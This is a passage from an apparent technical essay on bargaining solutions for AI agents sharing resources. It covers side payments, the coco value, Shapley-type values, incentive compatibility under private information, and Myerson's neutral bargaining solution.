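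Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If one owner has evidence that the other lacks, they might do better to trade it, perhaps in exchange for some initial weight, before they fix the policy. His theorem also does not specify what the initial weights should be. Critch notes that a policy of serving only player 1 is efficient, and that owners would still need to check that a policy gives each of them at least as much as having no agreement.

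## What changes when agents can pay one another?

Payments can make an agent accept a plan that it would otherwise refuse. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with two outcomes. One agent can decline to help, which leaves both agents with $0, or help, which costs it $1 and brings the other agent $3. Without payments it declines, because no lottery over the two outcomes gives it more than $0. If the other agent pays it $2 to help, each gains $1.

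### Choosing the plan first and dividing the gains afterwards

Suppose the utilities in the cluster example are amounts of money, so that Agent 1 earns x credits from its share of the cluster and Agent 2 earns √(1 − x). The total is largest at x = 0.75, where Agent 1 earns 0.75 and Agent 2 earns 0.5. If Agent 1 then pays 0.125 credits to Agent 2, both have 0.625. They could not both get 0.625 just by dividing the cluster, since a share of 0.625 for Agent 1 leaves Agent 2 with only 0.612.

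With payments, the frontier is the straight line on which the two utilities add up to 1.25. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions are all the same point on this line, where each agent gains 0.625. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible gain, which is 1.25 for both, so their gains are equal.

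Payments don't always help everyone. Without them, the Nash solution gave Agent 1 0.667 and Agent 2 0.577. A rule that allows payments and splits the total equally gives each agent 0.625, so Agent 1 does worse. Agent 1 might propose dividing the cluster first and trading afterwards. Moving from x = 2/3 to x = 0.75 adds only 0.006 to the total, and splitting that gain equally gives the agents about 0.670 and 0.580. Both approaches end at x = 0.75, but Agent 1 pays 0.080 instead of 0.125 if the trade comes second. Agents who can pay each other therefore still have to agree on whether payments are part of the original bargain or come after it.

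All of this depends on the numbers being amounts of money. Suppose they are ordinary utilities, and we write Agent 2's as 10√(1 − x). The sum is largest at x = 0, where it is 10. For an equal split, Agent 2 would take the whole cluster and pay 5 to Agent 1. But the whole cluster is worth only 1 to Agent 1, so this payment would be five times its best feasible outcome. Agent 2 has no way to make the payment, so Agent 1 ends up with nothing. If the 10 were money, the calculation would work, because Agent 2 would earn 10 credits from the cluster and could give 5 of them to Agent 1.

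### The coco value

In the cluster example, the disagreement point was given in advance. Often it depends on what each agent would do on its own, and this can be hard to separate from the bargaining. For two agents who can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai propose the cooperative–competitive value, or *coco value*, which takes both into account. Let A be the table of Agent 1's payoffs for every combination of actions, and B the table of Agent 2's. Each payoff splits into a shared part and a competitive part:

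A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2

B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

The agents have identical interests in the first part and opposite interests in the second. The coco value solves the two parts separately and adds the results:

Agent 1 gets max (A + B)/2 + minmax (A − B)/2

Agent 2 gets max (A + B)/2 − minmax (A − B)/2

Here "max" is the largest entry in the table. "Minmax" is the value of a game in which Agent 1 tries to maximize (A − B)/2 and Agent 2 tries to minimize it.

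*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) applies the formula to two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and Vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The table shows their daily profits in dollars, with Vendor 1's first.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
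|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there, and Vendor 1 earns 300 and Vendor 2 earns 100. Their largest total profit is 680, when Vendor 1 has the beach to itself, and half of that is 340. The coco value adjusts this equal split by a competitive term, which is half of Vendor 1's profit minus Vendor 2's. Vendor 1 tries to make this term large and Vendor 2 tries to make it small. It is 40 or 20 if Vendor 1 goes to the airport and 260 or 100 if Vendor 1 goes to the beach, depending on where Vendor 2 goes. Vendor 1 therefore chooses the beach and Vendor 2 does too, which makes the term 100. The coco value is 340 + 100 = 440 for Vendor 1 and 340 − 100 = 240 for Vendor 2. To reach these payoffs, Vendor 1 works the beach alone, earns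 600 and pays 160 to Vendor 2, who earns 80 at the airport.

If the vendors can make binding agreements but not payments, the Nash solution is a coin toss for the beach, which gives them 420 and 140 on average. Payments make both vendors better off here and avoid the waste of the coin toss, which half the time puts the vendor who earns $3 per customer at the airport.

Kalai and Kalai derive the value from five axioms. The first is that the total must be as large as possible. The second is that an agent whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell must get more than the other. The third is that adding a constant to an agent's payoffs adds the same constant to its value. The fourth is that an extra action that only mixes two existing ones changes nothing, and the fifth is that an agent never loses by having an extra action. The second axiom compares the two agents' payoffs directly,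 which makes sense when payoffs are in dollars but not when they are utilities on unrelated scales.

The coco value requires binding agreements, side payments and agents that are risk-neutral in money. It is limited to two agents, because the competitive part of the game has a minmax value only for two. An agent that can hurt the other more than itself gets a larger share, which makes the value vulnerable to threats. The formula also needs both agents' payoff tables, so agents with private utilities would have to report them honestly.

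### Exchange rates at which nobody has to pay

The method of *fictitious transfers* connects the case with payments to the case without them. Salamanca Lugo's *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions* describes how it works. The analyst chooses a weight for each agent and supposes that the agents can transfer weighted utility to each other without loss. The analyst then finds the largest weighted total and divides it so that both agents have the same weighted gain over disagreement. If the agents could reach that result without any transfers, it is the Nash solution. If not, the analyst tries other weights.

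For the cluster, only the ratio of the weights matters, so Agent 1's weight can stay at 1.

| Agent 2's weight | Agent 1's share at the largest weighted total | Weighted gains | Transfer needed for an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.50 | Agent 1 pays 0.125 |
| 1.155 | 0.667 | 0.667 and 0.667 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.438 | 0.438 and 1.125 | Agent 2 pays 0.344 |

With equal weights, an equal split would require a payment of 0.125, which the agents cannot make. With a weight of 1.5 for Agent 2, the payment would have to go the other way. At 1.155, the plan with the largest weighted total already splits that total equally, so no payment is needed, and the result is the Nash share, x = 2/3.

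The weights of 1.5 and 1.732 from the previous section have the same ratio, so they lead to the same plan. Each agent's weighted gain is then 1, half of the total, so no payment is necessary.

The ratio of the weights is the rate at which the agents can exchange utility near the solution. At x = 2/3, each unit of utility that Agent 2 gives up yields 1.155 units for Agent 1. The promise of 5 came from instead fixing both weights at 1 on an arbitrary scale.

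### Three or more agents

In a larger group, some agents may be able to cooperate without the rest, which affects what each agent can reasonably demand. When utility is transferable, a single number describes what a subgroup can achieve: the largest total its members can earn. The standard rule for dividing the whole group's total is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total when the agents join the group one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

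Suppose any two of three agents can complete a project worth 10 credits, and all three together can complete only one such project. The first agent to join adds nothing, the second adds 10 credits and the third adds nothing. Each agent is second in a third of the possible joining orders, so each gets 3.33 credits.

Now suppose the agents cannot pay each other, and each project produces fixed utilities. If Agents 1 and 2 work together, they get 5 each. If either of them works with Agent 3, Agent 3 gets 8 and its partner gets 2. An agent left out gets 0. The three can also agree on a lottery over the projects. Three rules extend the Shapley value to such cases, and they differ widely in this game. Calvo (2004), in *Single NTU-value solutions*, notes that all three reduce to the Nash solution when only the whole group can achieve anything.

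| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Harsanyi | 4.33 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Maschler–Owen | 2.33 | 2.33 | 5.33 |

Shapley's own extension, from 1969, uses fictitious transfers. It computes the ordinary Shapley value as if every subgroup could transfer weighted utility. The result is a solution if the whole group can reach it without transfers. Equal weights work here because the utilities from every project add up to 10. Each pair then counts as worth 10, as it did with credits, so each agent again gets 3.33. The group can reach this without transfers by using a lottery that chooses the project of Agents 1 and 2 with probability 7/12 and each of the other projects with probability 5/24.

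Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, objected that both Shapley's and Harsanyi's rules can give highly counter-intuitive results. Agents 1 and 2 can get 5 each without Agent 3, and neither can do better in any other project, so without payments they have no reason to accept the 3.33 that the Shapley rule gives them. If agents could pay one another in real credits, Agent 3 could offer Agent 1 a payment of 4 to leave Agent 2, so that Agent 1 would have 6 and Agent 3 would keep 4. Without payments, Agent 3 can offer Agent 1 only 2. The Shapley rule therefore treats Agent 3 as having bargaining power that depends on transfers it cannot make.

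Harsanyi's rule uses weights to compare gains but counts only what each subgroup can reach. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) explains that the weights must make the final plan the one with the largest weighted total, and that gains must be balanced at those same weights. Gains are balanced when Agent 1 gains as much from Agent 3's membership as Agent 3 gains from Agent 1's, and likewise for every other pair. In the example, Agents 1 and 2 would get 5 each on their own. In a pair that includes Agent 3, each agent would get only 2, because equal gains require Agent 3 to discard 6 of its 8. In the whole group, the agents get 4.33, 4.33 and 1.33. Agent 3's membership therefore leaves Agent 1 with 0.67 less than it would get with Agent 2 alone, and Agent 1's membership leaves Agent 3 with 0.67 less than it would get with Agent 2 alone.

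Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, computed Harsanyi's solutions for Roth's examples and reported that the difficulties "disappear". In this game they shrink but remain, and Agents 1 and 2 still give up 0.67 each for no obvious reason. But Harsanyi's rule does respond to what Agent 3 can offer. If Agent 3's projects gave it 9.8 and its partner 0.2, Agent 3 would receive 0.13 under Harsanyi's rule but still 3.33 under Shapley's.

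The Maschler–Owen rule calculates values for smaller groups first, then uses them for larger ones. In each group, it picks one agent at random. The others get what they would have had without that agent, and the picked agent gets whatever is left on the frontier. Each agent's value is its average payoff over all possible picks. If the rule picks Agent 3, Agents 1 and 2 get 5 each and Agent 3 gets nothing. Picking Agent 1 or Agent 2 leads to one of Agent 3's projects in the same way. Averaging the three outcomes gives 2.33 each to Agents 1 and 2, and 5.33 to Agent 3.

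Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in *Bargaining and value* (1996) that a negotiation procedure leads to this rule. A randomly chosen agent proposes a plan, which takes effect only if everyone accepts it. If anyone rejects it, there is a small chance that the proposer drops out and the others continue without that agent. The same procedure yields the Shapley value when agents can transfer utility, and the Nash solution when only the whole group can achieve anything.

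Agent 3 does so well under this procedure because Agents 1 and 2 cannot leave together. If Agent 1 makes a proposal and drops out, Agent 2 has to work with Agent 3 for a utility of 2. If Agents 1 and 2 could sign a contract with each other at the start, they would get 5 each. If agents instead meet in pairs at random, Agent 1 might accept 2 from Agent 3 for fear that Agent 2 would accept it first. This fits Harsanyi's (1980) reply to Roth in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, that general rules for cooperation often run into such difficulties and that it is better to model the negotiation itself.

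Axioms do little to settle the choice between Shapley's rule and Harsanyi's. In the survey *Advances in Value Theory*, Hart (1990) notes that essentially the same six axioms lead to both. Shapley's rule applies them only to the whole group's utilities, while Harsanyi's applies them to the utilities of every subgroup. Hart conjectures that Shapley's rule may suit large groups better. Aumann defended Shapley's rule in an argument with Roth, and Hart places the truth "somewhere in between".

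None of the three rules always gives a single answer, either. In an example of Calvo's, two creditors each claim 75 from an estate of 100. Either would get 75 by going to court alone. Together they can agree on (50, 50), (75, 0), (0, 75), (0, 0) or any lottery over these. The Maschler–Owen rule allows (50, 50), (56.25, 37.5) and (37.5, 56.25). A coin toss between the two unequal divisions would be fair, but it yields only 46.9 each on average. Calvo gets a single answer by changing what happens when talks break down. A creditor picked at random makes a final offer, which must give the other creditor the 75 they could get alone. Each creditor therefore expects 37.5 if talks break down, and bargaining from that point leads only to (50, 50).

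### What a price shows about benefit

If one agent pays another for something and both are satisfied, the buyer may seem to benefit more from it than the seller would have. The online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* argues along these lines. Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions ignore this difference in scale and give each of them 50 tokens, leaving Alice with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If Bob instead takes all the tokens and pays Alice half of the proceeds, both have $500 million.

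According to the essay, the mistake was in how the problem was described, not in the bargaining solutions. The description listed only ways to divide the tokens and left out options in which money changes hands. Without those options, nobody can tell whether Bob cares a billion times more about tokens or merely writes his utilities in larger numbers. Once payments are included, Bob's willingness to buy tokens shows which is true.

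Having Bob redeem all the tokens is efficient, because leaving Alice with tokens that are nearly worthless to her wastes about half a billion dollars. Splitting the money equally is harder to defend, because Bob gets $500 million with or without payments and Alice gets the whole improvement. If they had first divided the tokens equally and then traded, Bob would have bought Alice's 50 tokens for about $250 million and kept about $750 million. One reader objected that an equal split gives Bob nothing for his better exchange rate, since Alice would also get $500 million if both could redeem tokens at Bob's rate. The author replied that neither can obtain the billion dollars without the other's consent, and that if Bob had paid to acquire his ability, he should recover that cost before they split the rest.

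A price also does not show that one agent benefits more than another, unless both accept the convention that a dollar benefits everyone equally. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff describes a negotiation in which the other side rejected this convention. His company could save $5 million by buying ingredients through a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner pointed out that the money would change the lives of people on Nalebuff's side but hardly matter to its own. It therefore asked for 80% of the dollars, so that both sides would gain about the same utility.

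Nalebuff's side answered that if money mattered so little to the partner, the partner could easily give up 80% of it. Each side would then be making a similar sacrifice compared with getting the full $5 million. Both arguments assume that a dollar matters about four times as much to the smaller company. But the partner's argument equalizes gains and Nalebuff's equalizes sacrifices, so they lead to opposite divisions. Even when both sides agree on how to compare their utilities, that comparison doesn't determine a fair split.

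Experiments haven't settled whether people prefer equal gains or equal sacrifices. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which people divided tokens of unequal value and came closer to equal sacrifices. In Roth and Malouf's 1979 data, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

If the frontier is straight, scaling each side's best outcome to 1 makes the two principles agree on half each, which is also the Nash solution. If the frontier is bent, they can disagree. In Nalebuff's example, Bea wants a whole serving of broccoli and Abe wants only two thirds of one. If Abe and Bea measure gains from getting nothing, Nash's axioms give each of them half a serving. If they measure sacrifices from their ideal outcomes, the same axioms give Bea two thirds and Abe one third. Payments in money that both value linearly would straighten the frontier and remove this disagreement.

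### When a designer can assume transferable utility

Developers can let AI agents maximize their total utility and split it through payments if the agents share a currency that each values at a constant rate, the stakes are small, and no agent is likely to run out of money. The agents also need a way to enforce payment, such as escrow. Otherwise, Agent 1 could take three quarters of the cluster and never pay the 0.125 it owes.

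Compute credits can serve as a currency between two agents only if they buy something both can use besides time on the cluster being divided, or if their owners value leftover credits. If the credits are good only for time on that cluster, paying in credits is just another way of dividing it, and the frontier does not change. An agent that has no use for the credits it receives gives up computing time for nothing.

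*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that agents who share a system but have no money could trade influence instead, by transferring weight in the system's joint utility function. Critch's owners in effect do this when they bet on observations. Weights are a poor form of payment for an equal split, though, because their value changes with the amount already traded. In the cluster example, Agent 1 loses about 5% of the cluster when the ratio of Agent 2's weight to Agent 1's rises from 1 to 1.1, but almost 8% when it rises from 1.5 to 1.6.

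Large stakes cause a similar problem even with ordinary money. Take a company worth $1 million whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and a much larger company that values money linearly. If they can save $50,000 together, the Nash solution gives the smaller company about $24,800, so an equal split is a good approximation. If they can save $5 million, it gives the smaller company only $1.9 million. The smaller company gets less because it values its later dollars less than its first ones, so it is less willing to risk a breakdown to get them, not because the larger company needs more money to be equally happy, as Nalebuff's partner claimed.

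A budget limit affects the choice of plan as well as the payment. If Agent 1 has only 0.05 credits, it cannot pay 0.125 for its extra share of the cluster. Among the outcomes the agents can reach, the Nash solution gives Agent 1 70% of the cluster and has it pay all 0.05 credits, for utilities of about 0.65 and 0.60. So the agents can no longer choose the plan before settling the payment. In an auction, a budget limit can also give resources to an agent that values them less. An agent with 10 credits and a job worth 50 loses to one that bids 12 for a job worth 12.

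When any of these conditions is in doubt, the designer can include payments in the possible joint plans and have each agent value them with its utility function, like anything else. The Nash solution then applies even if credits are worth more to some agents than to others, or some agents can't afford to pay. If credits are worth the same to everyone and everyone can pay, the result is the same equal split. Including payments makes the set of plans to search larger and requires each agent to know how it values every amount of money it might pay or receive.

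## What can agents agree on when each one's utilities are private?

Computing a bargaining solution requires the agents' utility functions. If these are private, the agents have to report them, and an agent may do better by lying. In the cluster example, Agent 2's true utility is √(1 − x), and the Nash solution gives Agent 1 a share of x = 2/3. Suppose Agent 2 claims that its utility is 1 − x. The product of the reported gains is then x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2. Agent 2's true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707, while Agent 1's falls from 0.667 to 0.5. Agent 1 can't easily spot the lie, because many agents really do value every hour on a cluster equally.

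Stuart Armstrong argues in *Lying in negotiations* that an agent can exploit any bargaining solution by lying about its utilities. If Agent 2 knows Agent 1's utility function and Agent 1 is honest, Agent 2 can get any outcome that the solution would select for some possible partner of Agent 1, by claiming to have that partner's utility function. Under the Nash solution, for example, Agent 2 can get 90% of the cluster by claiming that any smaller share would be far worse for it than no deal. Using a disagreement point that neither agent can misreport limits the outcomes a liar can reach, but the liar can still get whichever of those outcomes it prefers.

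The argument assumes that Agent 2 knows how much it can demand. If Agent 1 secretly has other hardware that gives it a utility of 0.2, Agent 2's demand for 90% of the cluster leads to no deal, and Agent 2 gets nothing. Armstrong says that when both utilities are hidden, it is unclear how much a liar can gain. He also suggests inspecting a partner's code or history, and trading with many partners, so that a single lie has to work on all of them.

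Tossing a coin and letting the winner decide everything is safe from lying, but it can be wasteful, as the cluster example showed. Armstrong suspects that only variants of this rule are safe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. In very general settings, the only rule that makes honesty best for each agent, whatever the others report, is to let one fixed agent decide. Narrower problems allow other safe rules. For example, the agents could always split the cluster in half, which is efficient for these two and safe because it ignores what they report.

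### The revelation principle

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) uses a small example to show how much agents can achieve if they use each other's reports. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to them and either $100 or $20 to a potential buyer. Each trader knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Myerson calls a seller with a value of $0 and a buyer with a value of $100 "weak", because they would accept more prices. The other two types are "strong". Trade can benefit both sides unless both are strong.

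Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and recommends the price halfway between them. An honest weak seller gets $10 from a strong buyer and $50 from a weak one, for an expected profit of $30. If the weak seller claims to be strong, a strong buyer won't trade, but a weak buyer pays $90, so the expected profit is $45. A weak seller therefore does better by lying, even if the buyer is honest, so the rule is not incentive compatible.

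This rule still has an equilibrium in which the seller always claims to be strong and the buyer is honest, so they trade at $90 whenever the buyer is weak. A different mediator could get the same result from honest traders by ignoring the seller's report and recommending $90 whenever the buyer reports being weak.

This is always possible, by the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any negotiating procedure, there is an incentive-compatible rule that gives every combination of types the same outcome. Under this rule, the mediator asks each agent for its type, works out what that type would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by reporting a false type to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as that type would have acted, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

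An analysis of what agents could achieve by haggling, auctions or any other procedure therefore needs to cover only incentive-compatible rules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the principle doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the best equilibrium when a procedure has several.

Myerson applies the principle to plans that treat the seller and buyer alike. If both are weak, they trade at $50. If only one is weak, they trade with probability q, and the weak trader makes a profit of y when they do. An honest weak trader expects ½qy + 25. One who claims to be strong expects ½q(100 − y). Honesty therefore requires

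q ≤ 25 / (50 − y)

Also, y cannot exceed 20, because a strong trader would then lose money. The table shows three plans, each with the highest q that keeps traders honest.

| Weak trader's profit (y) | Chance of trade if one trader is weak (q) | Expected profit if weak | Expected profit if strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.833 | $33.33 | $0 |
| $10 | 0.625 | $28.13 | $3.13 |
| $0 | 0.5 | $25 | $5 |

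No incentive-compatible plan that both traders would accept wastes less than the plan in the top row. Even so, when one trader is weak and the other strong, they miss a profitable trade one time in six. The risk of losing the sale keeps weak traders honest. All three plans are *interim incentive efficient*, which means no other incentive-compatible plan is better for every type of both traders.

These plans also depend on the mediator keeping reports confidential. Under the plan in the top row, a weak seller who learned that the buyer was weak would claim to be strong, since a 5/6 chance of $80 is worth more than a guaranteed $50.

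### When only the value of no deal is private

In the trading example, the agents don't know whether they should trade at all. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) studies two players who know that they should agree. They also know how each of them values every possible agreement, and the only private information is how good or bad disagreement would be for each player. Whatever these private values are, some agreement or lottery over agreements is better for both than disagreement. However, each would rather have no deal than the other's favourite agreement, so they have to compromise.

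In their example, two players must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, possibly by lottery, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. A more risk-averse player finds the certain 25 cents more attractive. Suppose the dollar has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, while 25 cents has a utility of 0.4 for player 1 and 0.25 for player 2. If both players know these utilities, the Nash solution gives player 1 the dollar with probability ½(1 + 0.4 − 0.25) = 57.5%. If the utility of 25 cents is private, player 1 has a reason to claim 0.4 whatever its true value.

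Van Damme and Lang prove that if a rule always leads to an efficient agreement, it cannot reward such claims, at least when the players' types are statistically independent. The players never disagree under such a rule, so their payoffs never depend on the value of disagreement. Two types of player 1 that differ only in this value therefore rank the rule's possible lotteries in the same way. Because types are independent, they also expect the same reports from player 2. If one report led to a better lottery on average, both types would make it. An incentive-compatible rule must therefore give both the same expected utility.

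A rule can respond to these claims only if it sometimes lets the talks fail, because a player with a better outside option loses less when they do. Suppose player 1 gets 25 cents if talks fail, which has a utility of either 0.1 or 0.4 for that player, and that a report of 0.4 leads to disagreement with probability q. The 0.1 type will report honestly only if the 0.4 type's expected utility is at most 0.3q higher. Under full information, the Nash solution would make it 0.15 higher, so matching that difference would require at least a 50% chance of disagreement after every report of 0.4.

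Van Damme and Lang prove that correlation between the players' types doesn't help either if the Pareto frontier is a straight line and every combination of types is possible. This is true even if player 1 has a good outside option mostly when player 2 has a bad one, so that player 2 can partly check player 1's claim against its own situation. The frontier is straight in the dollar example, where the only efficient outcomes are the players' two favourites and lotteries between them. It is also straight when the players can pay each other without limit.

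The proof treats the reports as moves in a game, with utilities scaled to add up to 1 everywhere on the frontier. Since the rule is always efficient, anything one player gains by changing its report, the other loses. In such a game, there is a number v such that player 1 can guarantee itself v on average and player 2 can guarantee itself 1 − v, choosing their reports at random if necessary. Every type could use its player's strategy instead of telling the truth, so honesty must give every type of player 1 at least v and every type of player 2 at least 1 − v. These minimums add up to 1, so no type can get more than its minimum.

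The theorem fails if some combinations of types are impossible. Suppose the players know that exactly one of them has a good outside option. If both claim to have it, one is lying, and the rule can impose disagreement on both. This threat deters the lie and is never carried out when both are honest.

The result can also fail when the frontier is bent, types are correlated and both players have at least three types. Van Damme and Lang give an example in which a compromise is worth 0.7 to each player, while an even lottery between their favourites is worth only 0.5. The players almost never both have good outside options. If both claim to, the rule picks one of their favourites based on an arbitrary detail of their reports. Each favourite is efficient, but the gamble between them is bad enough to deter players from lying about their outside options. Honest players with good outside options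 can therefore get about 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the others. On a straight frontier, such a gamble would on average be no worse than a compromise. The result can also fail for three or more players with correlated types.

Equal gains are especially hard to achieve when outside options are private. A player whose outside option is better by 0.3 has to receive 0.3 more, and by the calculation above, this requires that the players be certain to disagree. When utility is transferable and types are independent, van Damme and Lang show that an equal-gains rule leads to disagreement unless both players have their worst possible outside option.

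The negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury, advises negotiators to improve their best alternative to an agreement. Van Damme and Lang consider this advice incomplete, since an alternative that the other side cannot verify may have no effect on the deal. An agent would have to prove its alternative, perhaps by accepting a delay that lowers its own utility. Where the theorem applies, a fixed lottery gives the players the same expected utilities as any efficient rule, so they never have to disclose their outside options.

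### Two extensions of the Nash solution

If an agreement is to reflect private information, the agents may have to accept some waste, and they still need a way to choose among the incentive-compatible rules. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's product for this purpose. They looked at the payoffs that agents can reach in a particular class of stable equilibria, and lotteries over them. In the form that Treutlein gives, their solution maximizes

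the product over all types t of (u_t − d_t)^p(t)

where u_t is type t's expected utility, d_t is its disagreement utility and p(t) is its prior probability. Each type is in effect a separate bargainer whose bargaining power is its probability.

Treutlein applies the formula to two kinds of agents with different values, one making up three quarters of the population and the other a quarter. Without a compromise, their utilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The solution raises them to about 0.92 and 0.39, whereas equal exponents would give about 0.88 and 0.48.

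The exponents are probabilities because relabelling types should not matter. If one type is split into two identical types with half its probability each, the product stays the same. Van Damme and Lang doubt that such a split is always harmless. In their example with a bent frontier, two of each player's types can be identical except for their names, and the rule uses the names to create the gamble that deters liars.

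Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derived a different extension, often called the neutral bargaining solution, from three axioms:

1. **Probability invariance:** an agent's choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities. If an event becomes half as likely but all the utilities in it double, the agent behaves as before, so the solution should not change.
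2. **Extension:** this is a version of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.
3. **Random dictatorship:** if a fair coin toss for the right to dictate the terms is itself interim incentive efficient, it is a solution.

Harsanyi and Selten's solution violates probability invariance, because its exponents change with the probabilities even if the utilities change to compensate.

In the trading example, a seller who could dictate the price, whether weak or strong, would ask $100 and sell only to a weak buyer. A buyer who could dictate the price would offer $0 and buy only from a weak seller. A coin toss to decide who dictates gives a weak trader half of $50, or $25, and a strong trader half of $10, or $5. This plan, shown in the bottom row of the table, is Myerson's solution. It also has the largest Harsanyi–Selten product of the three plans in the table.

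Traders who did not yet know their types would choose the top row instead, because it gives each of them $16.67 on average and the bottom row gives $15. Once they know their types, a strong trader can see that the top row gives them nothing, and a weak trader who argues for it reveals a weakness the other side can exploit. Van Damme and Lang cite a model by Kim in which, for this reason, both types propose the mediator that strong types prefer.

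Van Damme and Lang also doubt that either extension works for agents who can renegotiate. Under Myerson's solution, a weak trader and a strong one fail to trade half the time, although a trade would produce a gain of $20. If they can reopen talks after a failure, weak traders risk less by claiming to be strong, and the solution is no longer incentive compatible. It may suit AI agents whose owners can bind them to a protocol, but only if the owners don't restart the negotiation themselves.

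A model of how agents negotiate gives some support to Myerson's solution. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) studies a two-stage game in which private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the agents carry out their agreement. Under mild conditions, every interim-efficient result that the game approaches as the obstacles to bargaining disappear is one of Myerson's solutions.

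### Virtual utility

Myerson's solution is the Nash idea of an efficient and equal division, but on a different utility scale. An agent's *virtual utility* exaggerates the difference between its true type and any type that is tempted to imitate it. If only weak agents are tempted to imitate strong ones, as in the trading example, the formula in Salamanca (2018), in *On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments*, reduces to

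virtual utility if strong = u_strong + k × (u_strong − u_weak)

virtual utility if weak = u_weak

Here u_strong and u_weak are the utilities the two types would get from the same outcome. The number k is larger when the constraint that keeps weak agents honest is more restrictive, and when strong agents are rarer.

We can find k from the efficient plans in the table, under which a mixed pair sometimes trades and sometimes doesn't. On the virtual scale, this can be optimal only if such a trade creates no gain or loss. A strong seller values the object at $80 more than a weak seller does, so the strong seller's virtual cost is 80 + 80k. This equals a weak buyer's value of $100 when k = 1/4.

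| Trader | True value of the object | Virtual value |
|---|---|---|
| Weak seller | $0 | $0 |
| Strong seller | $80 | $100 |
| Weak buyer | $100 | $100 |
| Strong buyer | $20 | $0 |

When a strong seller and a weak buyer fail to trade, they waste $20 measured by their true values but nothing measured by their virtual values. The strong seller has to bargain as if the object were worth $100, because weak sellers could too easily imitate a seller who gave it up more readily.

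Virtual values also show why the bottom row of the earlier table is a fair division in Myerson's sense. Trade creates a virtual gain only when both traders are weak, and that gain is $100. If they split it equally, each weak trader expects $25, since half of all opponents are weak. A strong trader's virtual gain should be zero, and a true gain of $5 makes it 5 + ¼(5 − 25) = 0. In the top row, weak traders expect $33.33, which is more than the $25 they would expect from an equal split of the virtual gain.

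With three or more agents, one must again choose between Shapley's and Harsanyi's rules. Myerson also extended Shapley's rule to private information. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, describes a case where two uninformed agents can reach a fair and efficient agreement without a third agent, whose private information would complicate the deal. Myerson's rule still gives the third agent a considerable payoff. Salamanca's extension of Harsanyi's rule gives a more intuitive result in this case, but it has no solution in some other games.

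### What payments can and cannot restore

The buyer and seller already pay each other and value money linearly. If they knew each other's types, utility would be fully transferable and they would make every profitable trade. When types are private, payments don't guarantee that they make every profitable trade.

Payments can restore full efficiency if agents have to take part. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed payments that make honesty an equilibrium, always lead to an efficient plan and add up to zero, so they need no outside money. An earlier scheme by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves made honesty each agent's best choice whatever the others reported, but its payments generally left a surplus or a deficit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some agents would refuse to take part in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme once they know their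 own types.

The trading example shows both effects. If y is $25, the condition for honesty allows q = 1, and the traders never miss a profitable trade. A strong trader loses $5 on each trade, or $2.50 on average, and would rather not take part. But both traders would accept this plan before learning their types, because it gives each of them $17.50 on average, compared with $16.67 in the best voluntary plan. Owners of AI agents might therefore do better by committing to a protocol before they know what their agents will need.

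If agents can refuse after learning their types, no scheme of payments can ensure efficient trade here. Under efficient trade, a weak trader who claims to be strong still trades half the time, and gains $80 more from each trade than a truly strong trader would. Honest weak traders must therefore earn at least $40 more than strong ones. Strong traders must not lose, so a pair of traders needs an average profit of at least $40 between them, but efficient trade creates only $35. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this result in 1983. When a buyer and a seller have ranges of possible values and cannot be sure that trade is worthwhile, no incentive-compatible rule that both accept voluntarily is always efficient without an outside subsidy.

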